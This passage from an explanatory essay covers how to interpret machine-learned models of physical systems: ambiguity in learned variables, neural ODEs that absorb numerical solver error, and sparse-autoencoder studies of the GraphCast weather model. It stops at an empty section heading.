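A mass on a frictionless spring with ω = 1 has position x and velocity v. Its energy is E = ½(x² + v²), and its phase θ is how far it is through the oscillation, so that x = √(2E) cos θ and v = −√(2E) sin θ. Energy and phase are enough to predict the motion. A mass released from rest at x = 1 has E = 0.5 and θ = 0. After a sixth of an oscillation, θ is π/3 and E is still 0.5. Converting back gives x = 0.5 and v = −0.866, the same state that a calculation with position and velocity gives.

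There are also many choices that no physicist would make. One is to keep x but replace v with w = v + x³. This loses no information, because subtracting x³ from w gives v. The table shows the equations of motion for each choice.

| Variables | Equations of motion | Non-zero terms |
|---|---|---|
| x and v | dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −x | 2 |
| E and θ | dE/dt = 0, dθ/dt = 1 | 1 |
| x and w | dx/dt = w − x³, dw/dt = −x + 3x²w − 3x⁵ | 5 |

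All three sets of equations describe the same motion. A large network can learn the third set, and its prediction error would not show that a simpler set exists. If someone compared w with position, velocity and energy one at a time, none would match perfectly, much as happened with the double pendulum.

The number of variables, however, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Iten and colleagues proved that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least as many bottleneck numbers as the data have independent degrees of freedom. The decoder must be smooth because otherwise a network could store both 0.25 and 0.71 in the single number 0.2751 by interleaving their digits. Because a smooth, invertible change can alter the variables but not their number, Chen, Huang and colleagues could find a stable number of variables even though they didn't find stable variables.

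Columbia Engineering takes the changing variables to mean that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. That is true, but the alternatives may be less exotic than this suggests. Variables related by a function like h describe the same physics, just as a stretched map still shows the same country. The meaning of the two unnamed variables is not yet known, but they need not represent anything that physicists have missed.

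### What narrows the choice

A further requirement is needed to make a network's variables recognisable. A common one is that the variables be statistically independent, but many different sets of variables can meet it. For example, if an experimenter draws the spring's starting position and velocity independently from bell curves of equal width, energy and phase are also independent of each other.

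Requiring linear dynamics, where each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, excludes x and w. It allows position and velocity, any linear mixture of them, and energy and phase. Sparsity, a preference for equations with few terms, favours energy and phase. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) uses this kind of preference. It searches for variables and a short equation together, because the choice of variables determines how simple the equation can be.

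One reason to prefer position and velocity is that they change smoothly over time, whereas phase jumps from 2π back to 0 once in every oscillation. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) shows for several systems, including the double pendulum, that learned variables trace orderly paths when they are required to change smoothly and highly disorganised paths when they are not.

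Another reason physicists use position and velocity is that they remain convenient when the forces change. Friction, for example, adds just one term, −2γv, to the equation for velocity. If the spring is described by energy and phase instead, friction changes dE/dt from zero to −4γE sin²θ, and the phase no longer advances steadily. When a network is trained on one kind of spring, its training data contains no examples of such a change.

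Several proofs from 2026 show exactly how much freedom remains under particular assumptions:

- *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers systems that switch between different kinds of motion. If these differ enough, the data determine the variables up to weighted sums and added constants.
- *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) assumes that each variable evolves without affecting the others. Only the variables' order, signs, zero points and scales remain free.
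- *Meta-iLaD* (2026) uses data from varied environments and assumes that, given the previous state and the environment, the variables' next values are independent of one another. The data then separate the variables, but each may have a distorted scale, so an angle could appear as its exponential.
- *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) studies cells under different perturbations, such as changes to their genes. Variables that respond to the perturbations come out separately, up to order and scale, while the others may remain mixed together.

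Any of these proofs that assume the variables evolve separately don't apply to the angles and velocities of a double pendulum, because its arms pull on each other. The results for varied environments and perturbations suggest changing the system as well as watching it. Videos of double pendulums with different arm lengths might rule out mixtures that videos of a single one allow.

Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, reused the real videos that Chen, Huang and colleagues had studied. They penalized rapid changes in the variables while training a small network to predict each set of values from the previous one. For systems whose number of variables was already known, their estimates of that number tended to be more accurate than the older method's. The learned variables were also closer to those that people use, and symbolic regression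 could express them as formulas in the familiar quantities.

Even so, a network could learn other quantities instead of the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues give kinetic and potential energy as another way to describe a single pendulum, although those two numbers don't show which way it is swinging. *LyTimeT* (2025) combines attention, which helps the network ignore moving backgrounds, with a requirement that the learned motion be stable. Across five simulated and four real systems, it estimated the number of variables more accurately than the methods it was compared with, and its variables were closer to the physical ones.

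The clearest recent result is from *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network on low-resolution videos of a real single pendulum. The method, DySIB, compresses two short, overlapping stretches of video with the same encoder and trains the network to make the earlier summary predict the later one, without ever reconstructing the images. It predicts the later summary by adding a learned change to the earlier one, since a physical state should change only a little in a short time.

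With 1,000 training videos, the network arranged the pendulum's states in a flat ring. Apart from a rotation and a reflection, the direction from the centre closely matched the angle, and the distance from the centre the angular velocity plus a constant. A ring makes sense because the angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, which a single continuous number can't represent.

The two numbers the network stores therefore resemble horizontal and vertical positions on the ring, rather than the angle and angular velocity themselves. Martini and colleagues could recognise them because they already knew the pendulum's state and redrew it in the same form. For a lava lamp or a fire, nobody has such a drawing to compare with.

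## Networks that absorb the error of a numerical solver

Nobody could name two of the variables that a network learned from videos of a double pendulum. Researchers can avoid that problem by giving a network the usual variables, x, and training it to output only their rates of change, N(x). A standard numerical solver then steps the system forward. This design, called a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), looks easy to interpret because a physicist can compare the learned equation, dx/dt = N(x), with a known law.

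However, training usually compares the solver's result with the next measurement, rather than N(x) with the true rate of change. The solver introduces its own error, so a network can fit the data perfectly by learning a wrong equation whose error cancels the solver's. Mathematicians can work out quite precisely which wrong equation the network will learn, and researchers can often detect the problem by changing the step size.

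### A decay rate of −0.787

Suppose a quantity decays according to dx/dt = −x, and we measure it every 0.5 units of time. Each measurement is e^(−0.5), or about 0.607, times the one before. The simplest network has one adjustable number, w, and outputs wx as the rate of change.

If the solver takes one Euler step between measurements, it multiplies x by 1 + 0.5w. To fit the data perfectly, this factor must equal 0.607, so w = −0.787. The true rate, −1, would give 0.5, a much worse fit. Training therefore moves the network away from the right equation even if it starts there.

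The learned equation gives perfect predictions at times 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, as long as the step is 0.5. For a quantity that starts at 1, two steps of 0.25 give (1 − 0.25 × 0.787)² = 0.645 at time 0.5, while the true value is 0.607. The table shows how the result changes as the steps become shorter.

| Euler step | True equation (rate −1) | Learned equation (rate −0.787) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 |
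| 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.645 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.669 |
| Exact solution | 0.607 | 0.675 |

Shorter steps bring the true equation closer to the right answer and take the learned equation further from it.

A more accurate solver leaves less error to cancel. The explicit midpoint rule, which uses the rate of change halfway through the step, gives a learned rate of −1.077. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which combines four evaluations of the rate, gives −1.0008. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, derive the equation that determines these rates and show that a perfect fit is not always possible. For this decay, no value of w gives a perfect fit with the midpoint rule if the step is longer than about 0.69, or with RK4 if it is longer than about 1.31.

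### The inverse modified equation

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, prove a general version of this result. For a given true equation and solver, they look for an altered equation, which they call the inverse modified differential equation, from which the solver produces the true motion. *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) had already applied the idea to several kinds of network.

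For Euler's method with step h and a true equation dx/dt = f(x), the altered rate of change starts with these terms:

f + (h/2)f′f + (h²/6)(f″f² + f′²f) + …

Here f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of f. For the decay, f = −x and h = 0.5, so the terms add up to (−1 + 0.25 − 0.042 + …)x. Adding the next term gives −0.786x, which is very close to the learned equation.

The theorem says that a trained neural ODE approximates this altered equation under certain conditions:

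- The solver uses a fixed step, and the step is short enough.
- The true equation and the learned one are both smooth, with no very rapid variation.
- The network and solver together fit the motion well throughout the region of interest, not only at the training points.

The learned equation then differs from the altered one by at most about 1.6 times the remaining fitting error per unit of time, plus a term that shrinks extremely fast as the step gets shorter. The series usually doesn't converge, so the theorem uses only a limited number of its terms.

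The smoothness condition is needed because several equations can fit the same data. If the solver takes two Euler steps of 0.25 between measurements of the decay, rates of −0.885 and −7.115 both fit perfectly. With the second rate, x changes sign at the first step and changes back at the second. The true equation can also be ambiguous, because a force that goes through a complete cycle between measurements may have no effect on the measured values. Zhu and colleagues expect that training will usually find the smoother equation without being forced to, since networks tend to learn slow variation first.

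They tested the theory on a pendulum, a damped oscillator and the chaotic Lorenz equations. Because they knew the true equations, they could calculate the altered ones. When they solved the learned equations accurately, the trajectories followed the altered equations more closely than the true ones.

The theorem also predicts that the error in the learned equation is roughly proportional to the step size h for Euler's method and to h² for the midpoint rule. On the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01 and 1.97, so halving the step halved the error with Euler's method and divided it by almost four with the midpoint rule.

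### Friction that the spring does not have

The learned equation can describe a different kind of system from the real one. Consider a frictionless spring with ω = 1, measured every 0.1 units of time. With Euler steps of the same length, the equation that fits perfectly is

dx/dt = −0.050x + 0.998v and dv/dt = −0.998x − 0.050v

The terms with −0.050 act like friction. In an accurate solution of this equation, the swings shrink by about 27 per cent in each oscillation. During training, the false friction exactly cancels the energy that Euler's method adds at every step. The network and solver together multiply each state by the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), so their prediction is exact even though the equation is wrong.

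More accurate solvers can produce the opposite error. Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, used RK4 to fit a network to a damped pendulum. The fit was good at the measured times, but solving the learned equation accurately gave growing swings. Lu and Tsai explain that the range of rates for which RK4's results don't grow includes some for which the true solution does grow, so training can settle on an equation with one of those rates.

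Lu and Tsai warn that shorter steps or a higher-order explicit solver won't necessarily remove this effect, but shorter steps can make it much smaller. For a frictionless spring measured four times per oscillation, the equation that fits perfectly when solved with RK4 has swings that grow by about 36 per cent in each oscillation. With ten measurements per oscillation, they grow by only about 0.4 per cent. Lu and Tsai's plots also show the learned rate approaching the true one as the step shrinks.

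They recommend the implicit midpoint rule, which keeps frictionless systems frictionless and damped systems damped. Like leapfrog, it is symplectic, meaning it preserves a geometric property of frictionless motion. *Deep Hamiltonian networks based on symplectic integrators* (2020) proves that if a system has a conserved energy, its inverse modified equation for a symplectic solver also has a conserved energy. It also proves that non-symplectic solvers, including every explicit Runge–Kutta method, can't guarantee this.

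A network can conserve energy and still model the wrong system. When trained with the implicit midpoint rule on four measurements per oscillation, it learns a spring that conserves energy but oscillates 1.27 times as fast as the real one. A researcher who checked only energy conservation would miss this error.

### Testing with another solver

*ResNet After All?* (Ott, Katiyar and colleagues, 2020) studied how much trained networks depend on their solvers, using neural ODEs that classify data. The learned equation moves each data point for a fixed time of 1, and a final layer assigns a class based on where the point ends up. In one task, the points lay on three concentric circles, with the inner and outer circles in the same class.

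They trained networks with many different step sizes, then tested them without retraining, using steps from half to twice the training length. They also took networks trained with Euler's method and tested them with the midpoint rule and RK4. A network trained with steps of ½ classified the circles very accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply with steps of ¼. With steps of ½, paths from different classes had crossed, which exact solutions of the differential equation can't do. The final layer relied on those crossings to separate the classes, and they disappeared with shorter steps.

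Below a critical step size, switching to an equally accurate or better solver made no clear difference. For the circles, the critical step corresponded to between 65 and 129 evaluations of the network per forecast. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it corresponded to between 17 and 33. Accuracy at the training step didn't clearly depend on the step size, so it couldn't be used to detect a step that was too large. Solvers that adjust their step size automatically had the same problem when their error tolerance was too loose.

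Ott and colleagues also developed a way to adjust the step during training. Every 50 rounds, the program compares the network's accuracy with its accuracy under a better solver. If the two differ by more than 10 percentage points, the program halves the step, and otherwise it lengthens the step by 10 per cent. On the circles, the network reached an accuracy of 98.9 per cent, about the same as with a manual search for the best step.

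An earlier version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), includes a task that, unlike these classification tasks, has a true equation of motion to recover. A particle with friction moves through a landscape with three valleys, and the network must predict which valley the particle will stop in. Paths crossed when the training step was ⅛ but not when it was 1/256.

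Even so, the learned equation didn't match the true one. The true equation has a resting point in each valley, while the learned one pushed particles from different classes into different regions. The network was trained only on which valley each particle ended in, so it didn't have to reproduce the paths. A network whose results don't depend on the solver has learned a real differential equation, but it may not be the one that governs the system.

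### The convergence test

Numerical analysts routinely check a new solver by shortening its steps and confirming that the error falls at the expected rate. Krishnapriyan and colleagues adapted this check for trained networks:

1. Train the network with steps of length Δt and measure its error on trajectories kept out of training.
2. Forecast the same trajectories again with a range of shorter and longer steps.
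3. Pass the network if its error with shorter steps falls, or levels off near the error at Δt. Fail it if the error rises.

The test needs no extra measurements, because two forecast steps of Δt/2 end at a time that already has a measurement.

They first trained networks on a frictionless spring, with measurements 0.1 apart. The networks had only four adjustable numbers, enough to represent the true equation exactly. With Euler's method, the error was very low at a step of 0.1 but rose sharply at shorter or longer steps. With RK4, the error fell as the steps became shorter and then levelled off.

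RK4 isn't always good enough, however. On springs measured every 0.01 units of time, only the Euler network failed. At intervals of 0.2 the midpoint network failed too, and at 0.5 the RK4 network did as well. The pattern was similar for a pendulum.

Networks that passed could also predict a system's behavior between measurements. Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained networks on snapshots of a swirling fluid taken at time intervals of 0.5. The RK4 network produced accurate flow patterns with steps of 0.25 and 0.8, while the Euler network was accurate only at 0.5. An RK4 network trained on a pendulum also forecast swings from new starting angles, using steps a hundred times shorter than the interval between training measurements.

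Methods that produce a readable formula can have the same problem. Krishnapriyan and colleagues ran the test on SINDy, which fits a short equation to estimated rates of change. The simplest estimate divides the change between two measurements by the time between them, which is Euler's method rearranged. SINDy failed the test with this estimate and passed with a fourth-order one. For the spring, the simple estimate leads to the same false friction as an Euler network, and a reader could easily mistake the friction terms in SINDy's equation for a discovery.

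The test can miss the problem when a network fits the data poorly. In the decay example, RK4 shifts the best rate from −1 to −1.0008. If imperfect training moves the rate by another 0.01, that error dominates at every step size and the network passes. A pass means the solver's contribution is small compared with the network's other errors. Krishnapriyan and colleagues add that passing doesn't prove the network has found the true equation. They didn't include chaotic systems in their tests.

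### Recovering the true equation

A network that has learned the rate −0.787 is hard to classify as either familiar or opaque. Its equation is physically wrong, because it makes the decay 21 per cent too slow. But anyone who knows the rate and the solver can work out what the network will predict at any step size, including its error with steps of 0.25. The method is interpretable by that standard, though it is reliable only with steps of 0.5.

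The description above started from the true equation, which researchers usually don't have. They can often work backwards instead. One Euler step multiplies x by 1 + hw, so the true rate must be ln(1 + hw)/h. For w = −0.787 and h = 0.5, this is −1. If there is no exact formula, a series gives successive corrections:

w − hw²/2 + h²w³/3 − …

The first three totals are −0.787, −0.942 and −0.982. The correction requires a good fit and a record of the solver and step size, so an equation published without the solver and step size could permanently mislead people.

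In *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians*, Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of correction to learned energy functions. They trained networks on noisy measurements of systems whose energy doesn't split into one part for position and another for momentum. Symplectic solvers generally have to solve an equation at every step for such systems, so the researchers made a quick first guess at the solution and refined it a few times. Correcting the learned energy afterwards brought it closer to the true energy without a more accurate solver.

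If researchers already know the equation, they can keep it in readable form and train a network to correct only the solver. *Neural network-enhanced integrators for simulating ordinary differential equations* (2025) analyses this approach, in which the network's correction is multiplied by a power of the step size h. For Euler's method, the multiplier is h². In the decay example, the correction has to add 0.107x at a step of 0.5, so at a step of 0.25 it shrinks to 0.027x. Two of these shorter steps multiply x by 0.603, which is much closer to the true 0.607 than the 0.645 from the network that had absorbed the error.

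Many newer networks don't use a separate solver. Neural operators, which turn one whole field, such as a fluid's velocity, into another, can take the length of the forecast as an input. Poseidon, the fluid network from the energy experiments, works like this, and its training uses the rule that two short forecasts in a row should give the same result as one long one. Checking whether two successive forecasts of length 0.25 match one of length 0.5 would be a natural version of the convergence test. Krishnapriyan and colleagues suggest that their approach could help test neural operators, which should also give consistent results on coarser and finer grids.

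Duthé and colleagues suggest that transformers may also approximate an inverse modified equation, because they predict one fixed step at a time. They present this as an analogy and did not test it. Testing it would be harder than for a neural ODE, because an ordinary transformer has no separate rate of change to inspect and no step size to shorten.

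## GraphCast and the weather

GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, predicts the state of the atmosphere in six-hour steps. Its forecasts rival those of the leading physics-based models and are sometimes better. Researchers have found patterns in its hidden states that follow cyclones, and they can strengthen a hurricane in the forecast by amplifying one of these patterns. But nobody has yet described how GraphCast computes each state of the atmosphere from the last. Tests on GraphCast and similar models suggest that they don't solve the full equations of the atmosphere, although their forecasts keep many of the same physical balances.

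### Sixteen layers for six hours

GraphCast receives the state of the atmosphere at two times, now and six hours ago. Each state gives the wind, temperature, humidity and other variables on a quarter-degree grid, at 37 levels of air pressure and at the surface. GraphCast computes the next state in three stages:

1. The encoder gathers the values around each of 40,962 points on a coarser mesh and turns them into a list of 512 numbers per point.
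2. The processor updates these lists in 16 layers. In each layer, every point receives messages from the points it is linked to, adds them up and uses the total to change its own list.
3. The decoder turns the lists back into weather on the original grid, as a change to add to the current state.

GraphCast runs 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast, feeding its predictions from each run into the next. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

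The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. After six rounds of splitting every triangle into four, neighbouring points are roughly 120 kilometres apart. GraphCast also keeps the links from each earlier round, the longest of which span about 7,000 kilometres, so information can cross the globe in a few layers.

Cranmer and colleagues could read forces from a graph network's messages only when they limited what the messages could contain. GraphCast's messages have 512 numbers and no such limit, so there is little reason to expect a force in them. The model still forecasts phenomena that it wasn't specifically trained to forecast. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model predicted atmospheric rivers, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the rain to the US West Coast, 10 to 25 per cent better than HRES, a physics-based model.

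### A dictionary of 4,096 features

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used sparse autoencoders to search GraphCast's hidden states. They ran the model for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 snapshot over 40 years and recorded the hidden states at the eighth layer, 2.39 billion in all. Their main autoencoder has a dictionary of 4,096 features and rebuilds each hidden state from a fixed offset and the 32 features with the largest weights, called activations.

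Many features follow daily or yearly cycles. One activates over rain forests during the day, and another follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Two rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts.

MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers sea ice, but they note that they show only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks at about the same time every year, and GraphCast receives the date, so a feature that only marked the polar winter would also correlate with the ice. Years with unusually little ice would be a better test, because the date alone can't reveal them.

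As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. It also found daily and seasonal features, so GraphCast doesn't need training to produce those cycles. Its most active features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained GraphCast looked much more like weather. They made this comparison by eye, and a cyclone score for the untrained copy would make it more convincing.

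### Finding cyclones

To find a feature for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had labeled every cyclone. For each feature, they fitted a probe that predicts whether a mesh point lies inside a cyclone from that feature's activation alone. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of points marked by the probe that lie inside a cyclone) with recall (the share of cyclone points that the probe marks). If there are 100 cyclone points and a probe marks 100 points, 48 of them correctly, its F1 is 0.48.

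That was the score of the best feature, number 3243. The best single neuron, one of the 512 numbers in the list, scored 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette describe 0.01 as essentially random, but a detector of rare events can do much better than chance and still get a low F1 score. There are about 10,000 other points for each cyclone point, so a neuron that marked every cyclone point and 2 per cent of the others would score only 0.01, while a coin toss would score about 0.0002. Networks also tend to spread a quantity over many neurons, so a linear probe on all 512 would be harder for the feature to beat than any single neuron.

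The features' advantage over single neurons depended on the phenomenon. For atmospheric rivers, the best neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, which was competitive with the features. For blocking, in which an area of high pressure stalls for days, no feature scored above 0.1.

### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

A feature's activation can correlate with cyclones without affecting the forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette changed feature 3243 in a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021. At every six-hour step, they multiplied its activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and then ran the remaining layers. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and smaller ones gave a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and died away over land, except at the largest factor, where it grew without limit.

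They then checked whether the altered storms were physically possible. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances two outward forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At Ida's latitude, 50 kilometres from the eye, both sides of the equation must equal about 0.054 metres per second squared for a wind of 50 metres per second. If the wind rises by 10 per cent, the pressure surface must become about 20 per cent steeper. For moderate changes to the feature, the winds in GraphCast's forecast stayed close to those calculated from its pressure field.

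Changing one feature therefore changed wind and pressure together in the right proportion. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the direction the feature represents, but it doesn't show that GraphCast calculates the balance of forces. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the later layers may have repaired the altered state. A network trained only on realistic weather could make many kinds of altered state realistic again.

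Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to change two other features in seven rapidly strengthening storms. One feature tends to activate in convection (rising air) and the other where air near the surface is spinning. Gu and Last estimated each feature's normal activation from storm-free days at the same place and time of year, then scaled only the activation above it. If the normal activation is 1 and the storm raises it to 5, a factor of 0 brings it back to 1 and a factor of 2 raises it to 9.

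Removing the excess made the storms deepen less, by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the convection features and 3.0 for the spin features. Doing the same to comparison features that were equally active worldwide changed the deepening by less than 0.1 hectopascals. But inside the storms, these comparison features were only about 2 per cent as active as the convection features, so there was almost no excess to remove.

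GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast such storms strengthen, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. With the best factor for each storm, the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51 per cent. A forecaster couldn't know that factor in advance, however. When Gu and Last chose it from the other six storms, the advantage disappeared:

| Forecast | Median error (hectopascals) |
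|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.40 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.43 |
| Spin feature amplified | 2.54 |
| Average error of the other six storms added | 2.28 |

The spin feature still gave a large improvement, but so did a simple statistical correction applied without changing the network. Because the forecasts made these storms too weak, anything that deepened them moderately would have reduced the error. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the error comes from GraphCast's handling of spin. Gu and Last also measured errors against ERA5, whose pressures for these storms are more than 40 hectopascals higher than the best measurements.

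### Features tied to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette found some features that follow GraphCast's own mesh instead of the weather, and described them as spurious. Gu and Last tested whether GraphCast needs them. They rotated the whole atmosphere around the Earth's axis by five different angles and found six features that stayed at the same mesh points while the weather moved.

Setting one of these features to zero throughout a two-day forecast raised the error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface by 1.5 metres, or 19 per cent. This error is a standard measure of forecast quality. Removing a feature that covered a similar number of points but had a fixed pattern over land had almost no effect. Many of the other mesh features mattered less, especially those that covered fewer points.

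So at least one feature with no known physical meaning contributes a good deal to the forecast. GraphCast may still not be using unfamiliar physics. A mesh point with links thousands of kilometres long receives very different messages than points without such links do, and may have to process them differently. Conventional weather programs also contain code that manages their grids and has nothing to do with the weather. Gu and Last suggest that the mesh features might help carry local signals around the globe, but their one preliminary test found no sign of this.

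### Other autoencoders, other features

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the features depend on the autoencoder. For each of GraphCast's 16 layers, they trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 six-hourly times.

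At the eighth layer, the F1 of the best feature for a cyclone's position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five autoencoders. The top of this range is close to MacMillan and Ouellette's 0.48, but the scores aren't strictly comparable. Liu and colleagues calculated the overlap between a feature's active points and the cyclone's footprint at each time, then took the median. The best feature scored 0.308 higher than the second best in one autoencoder, but only 0.027 higher in another. Calling any one of these features GraphCast's cyclone feature would therefore be misleading.

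Liu and colleagues also measured how many features share the information about each property of a cyclone. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score for a property, the effective number of features is 1/Σpᵢ². It equals 1 if one feature has the entire score and 10 if ten features share it equally. In their main autoencoder, the number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the shape of the pressure field and 703 for intensity. The figure for intensity probably exaggerates how widely GraphCast spreads that information, because any feature that matched intensity better than one that never activated received a score. A smaller group of features carried information about both position and shape, with an effective number of about four.

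Comparing layers gives the most informative result about the computation. For each layer, Liu and colleagues chose the feature that best matched the cyclone's current position, then compared the same activation with the cyclone's position six hours later. Up to the seventh layer, the feature matched the current position at least as well as the future one. From the eighth layer on, it matched the future position better, and the shape of the pressure field shifted from the ninth. This result is more convincing because choosing features by their match with the current position should work against it. The distance involved is small, though. A cyclone moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers 120 kilometres in six hours, about the spacing of the mesh points.

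Liu and colleagues stress that these results show that features correspond to weather phenomena, not that GraphCast uses those features to make its forecasts. They cite similar findings for atmospheric rivers in *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), where features tracked the rivers' intensity and persisted from layer to layer.

The autoencoder's design matters as well as its random seed. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) studied SONNY, a smaller weather transformer, with an autoencoder called KAN-SAE. An ordinary autoencoder of this type sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while KAN-SAE learns a separate curve for each feature. KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 features, compared with 566 for the ordinary version, but its reconstructions explained 84.2 per cent of the variation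 in the hidden states instead of 86.6.

One KAN-SAE feature peaked over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019, while the ordinary version's closest match lay over the Middle East. Adding the KAN-SAE feature to the hidden state warmed the one-day forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 degrees on average, in almost exact proportion to the amount added. This proportionality is weak evidence for a heatwave scale inside SONNY, since small changes to any smooth network have roughly proportional effects. The abstract says that steering also confirmed a typhoon feature, but Cheon steered only the heatwave feature in the experiments. Cheon also describes a circuit in which features from an early layer drive the heatwave feature, but the only evidence for it is correlations of about 0.9 and −0.9.

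### What each layer adds to the forecast

Features describe what a hidden state contains, but explaining a method also requires describing how one state leads to the next. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by turning GraphCast's intermediate states into weather maps. GraphCast's decoder can't process those states directly because earlier layers store information along different directions, so Beylich and colleagues trained a "translator" for each layer, a single matrix and offset used at every mesh point, to convert its states into a form the decoder can use. They did the same for Aurora, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, and for the smaller ArchesWeather.

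GraphCast's encoder and decoder can produce a forecast without the 16 layers between them. For most variables, this forecast's error is about 30 to 70 per cent of the error from assuming that the weather won't change. Its predicted changes in height at the 500-hectopascal level correlate at 0.82 with those of the full model. Without these layers, the mesh points don't exchange messages, so the forecast must come from local conditions, the recent trend, the location and the time. The large atmospheric waves appear further downstream in the forecast, so it doesn't just repeat the last six hours' change.

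The 16 layers then refine this first forecast, starting with broad patterns and moving on to finer ones. For the same heights, the typical wavelength of the corrections shrinks from about 3,100 kilometres to about 560. Aurora and ArchesWeather also go from large to small scales, but less smoothly. Beylich and colleagues think this order makes sense because most of the atmosphere's variation, and so most of the error, is at large scales.

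They also checked for geostrophic balance, in which the force from pressure differences cancels the deflecting effect of the Earth's rotation. At a latitude of 45 degrees, a pressure surface that falls by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres should come with a wind of about 9.5 metres per second. Large-scale winds in GraphCast's forecasts are close to balance from the first decoded state. At small scales, the imbalance shrinks by about 30 per cent across the layers.

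A conventional program would cover the six hours in many short time steps. This experiment can't rule out that GraphCast's layers do something similar, because Beylich and colleagues trained every translator to reproduce the final state. If the eighth layer held the weather three hours ahead, its translator would have learned to convert that into a six-hour forecast as well as it could. Still, a first guess followed by corrections at ever smaller scales looks more like successive refinement than stepping through time.

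Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, propose a method that would be new to meteorology. They treat each mesh point's list of numbers as the position of a particle in a space of many dimensions. Craig and colleagues explain in slides for a talk of the same title that the layers can then be read as steps of coupled differential equations, with depth in place of time. Their hypothesis is that the particles move downhill towards the minimum of a learned "free energy" F:

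dX/ds = −∇F(X)

where X is the position of all the particles and s is the depth in the network. F can then only decrease from layer to layer, at the rate |∇F|². The order from large to small scales is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that large errors are worth correcting first. Until someone writes down F and uses it to predict what a layer will do, GraphCast's method remains opaque.

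### Disturbing the atmosphere

Researchers can also learn about a model's method by testing it on situations where physicists know the right response. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) did this with Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on ERA5. Each experiment added one disturbance to an average winter atmosphere, which never occurs on a real day. One experiment steadily heated a patch of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. Another changed only the height of the pressure surface, so the winds no longer matched it.

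Pangu-Weather's responses broadly matched theory. Waves spread from the heated region towards higher latitudes, and the winds adjusted to the change in pressure. Past weather records contain no close match for an average atmosphere with a single disturbance, so these results are evidence against the idea that the model simply finds the most similar past weather and copies what followed. They suggest that it learned general relations between variables, but they don't show how it computes them.

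More recent models vary a lot on tests of this kind. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four models perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast, then checked whether they corrected the other variables. Two did so sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that such corrections mostly fail. Both were "foundation" models, built for many purposes, unlike GraphCast, which was also tested.

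*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) compared a neural network with a physics-based model during Storm Poly. The network's winds moved further from geostrophic balance as the forecast went on, while the physics-based model's imbalance stayed smaller and steadier. Beylich and colleagues found good balance in GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, but only over a single step.

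### The missing butterfly effect

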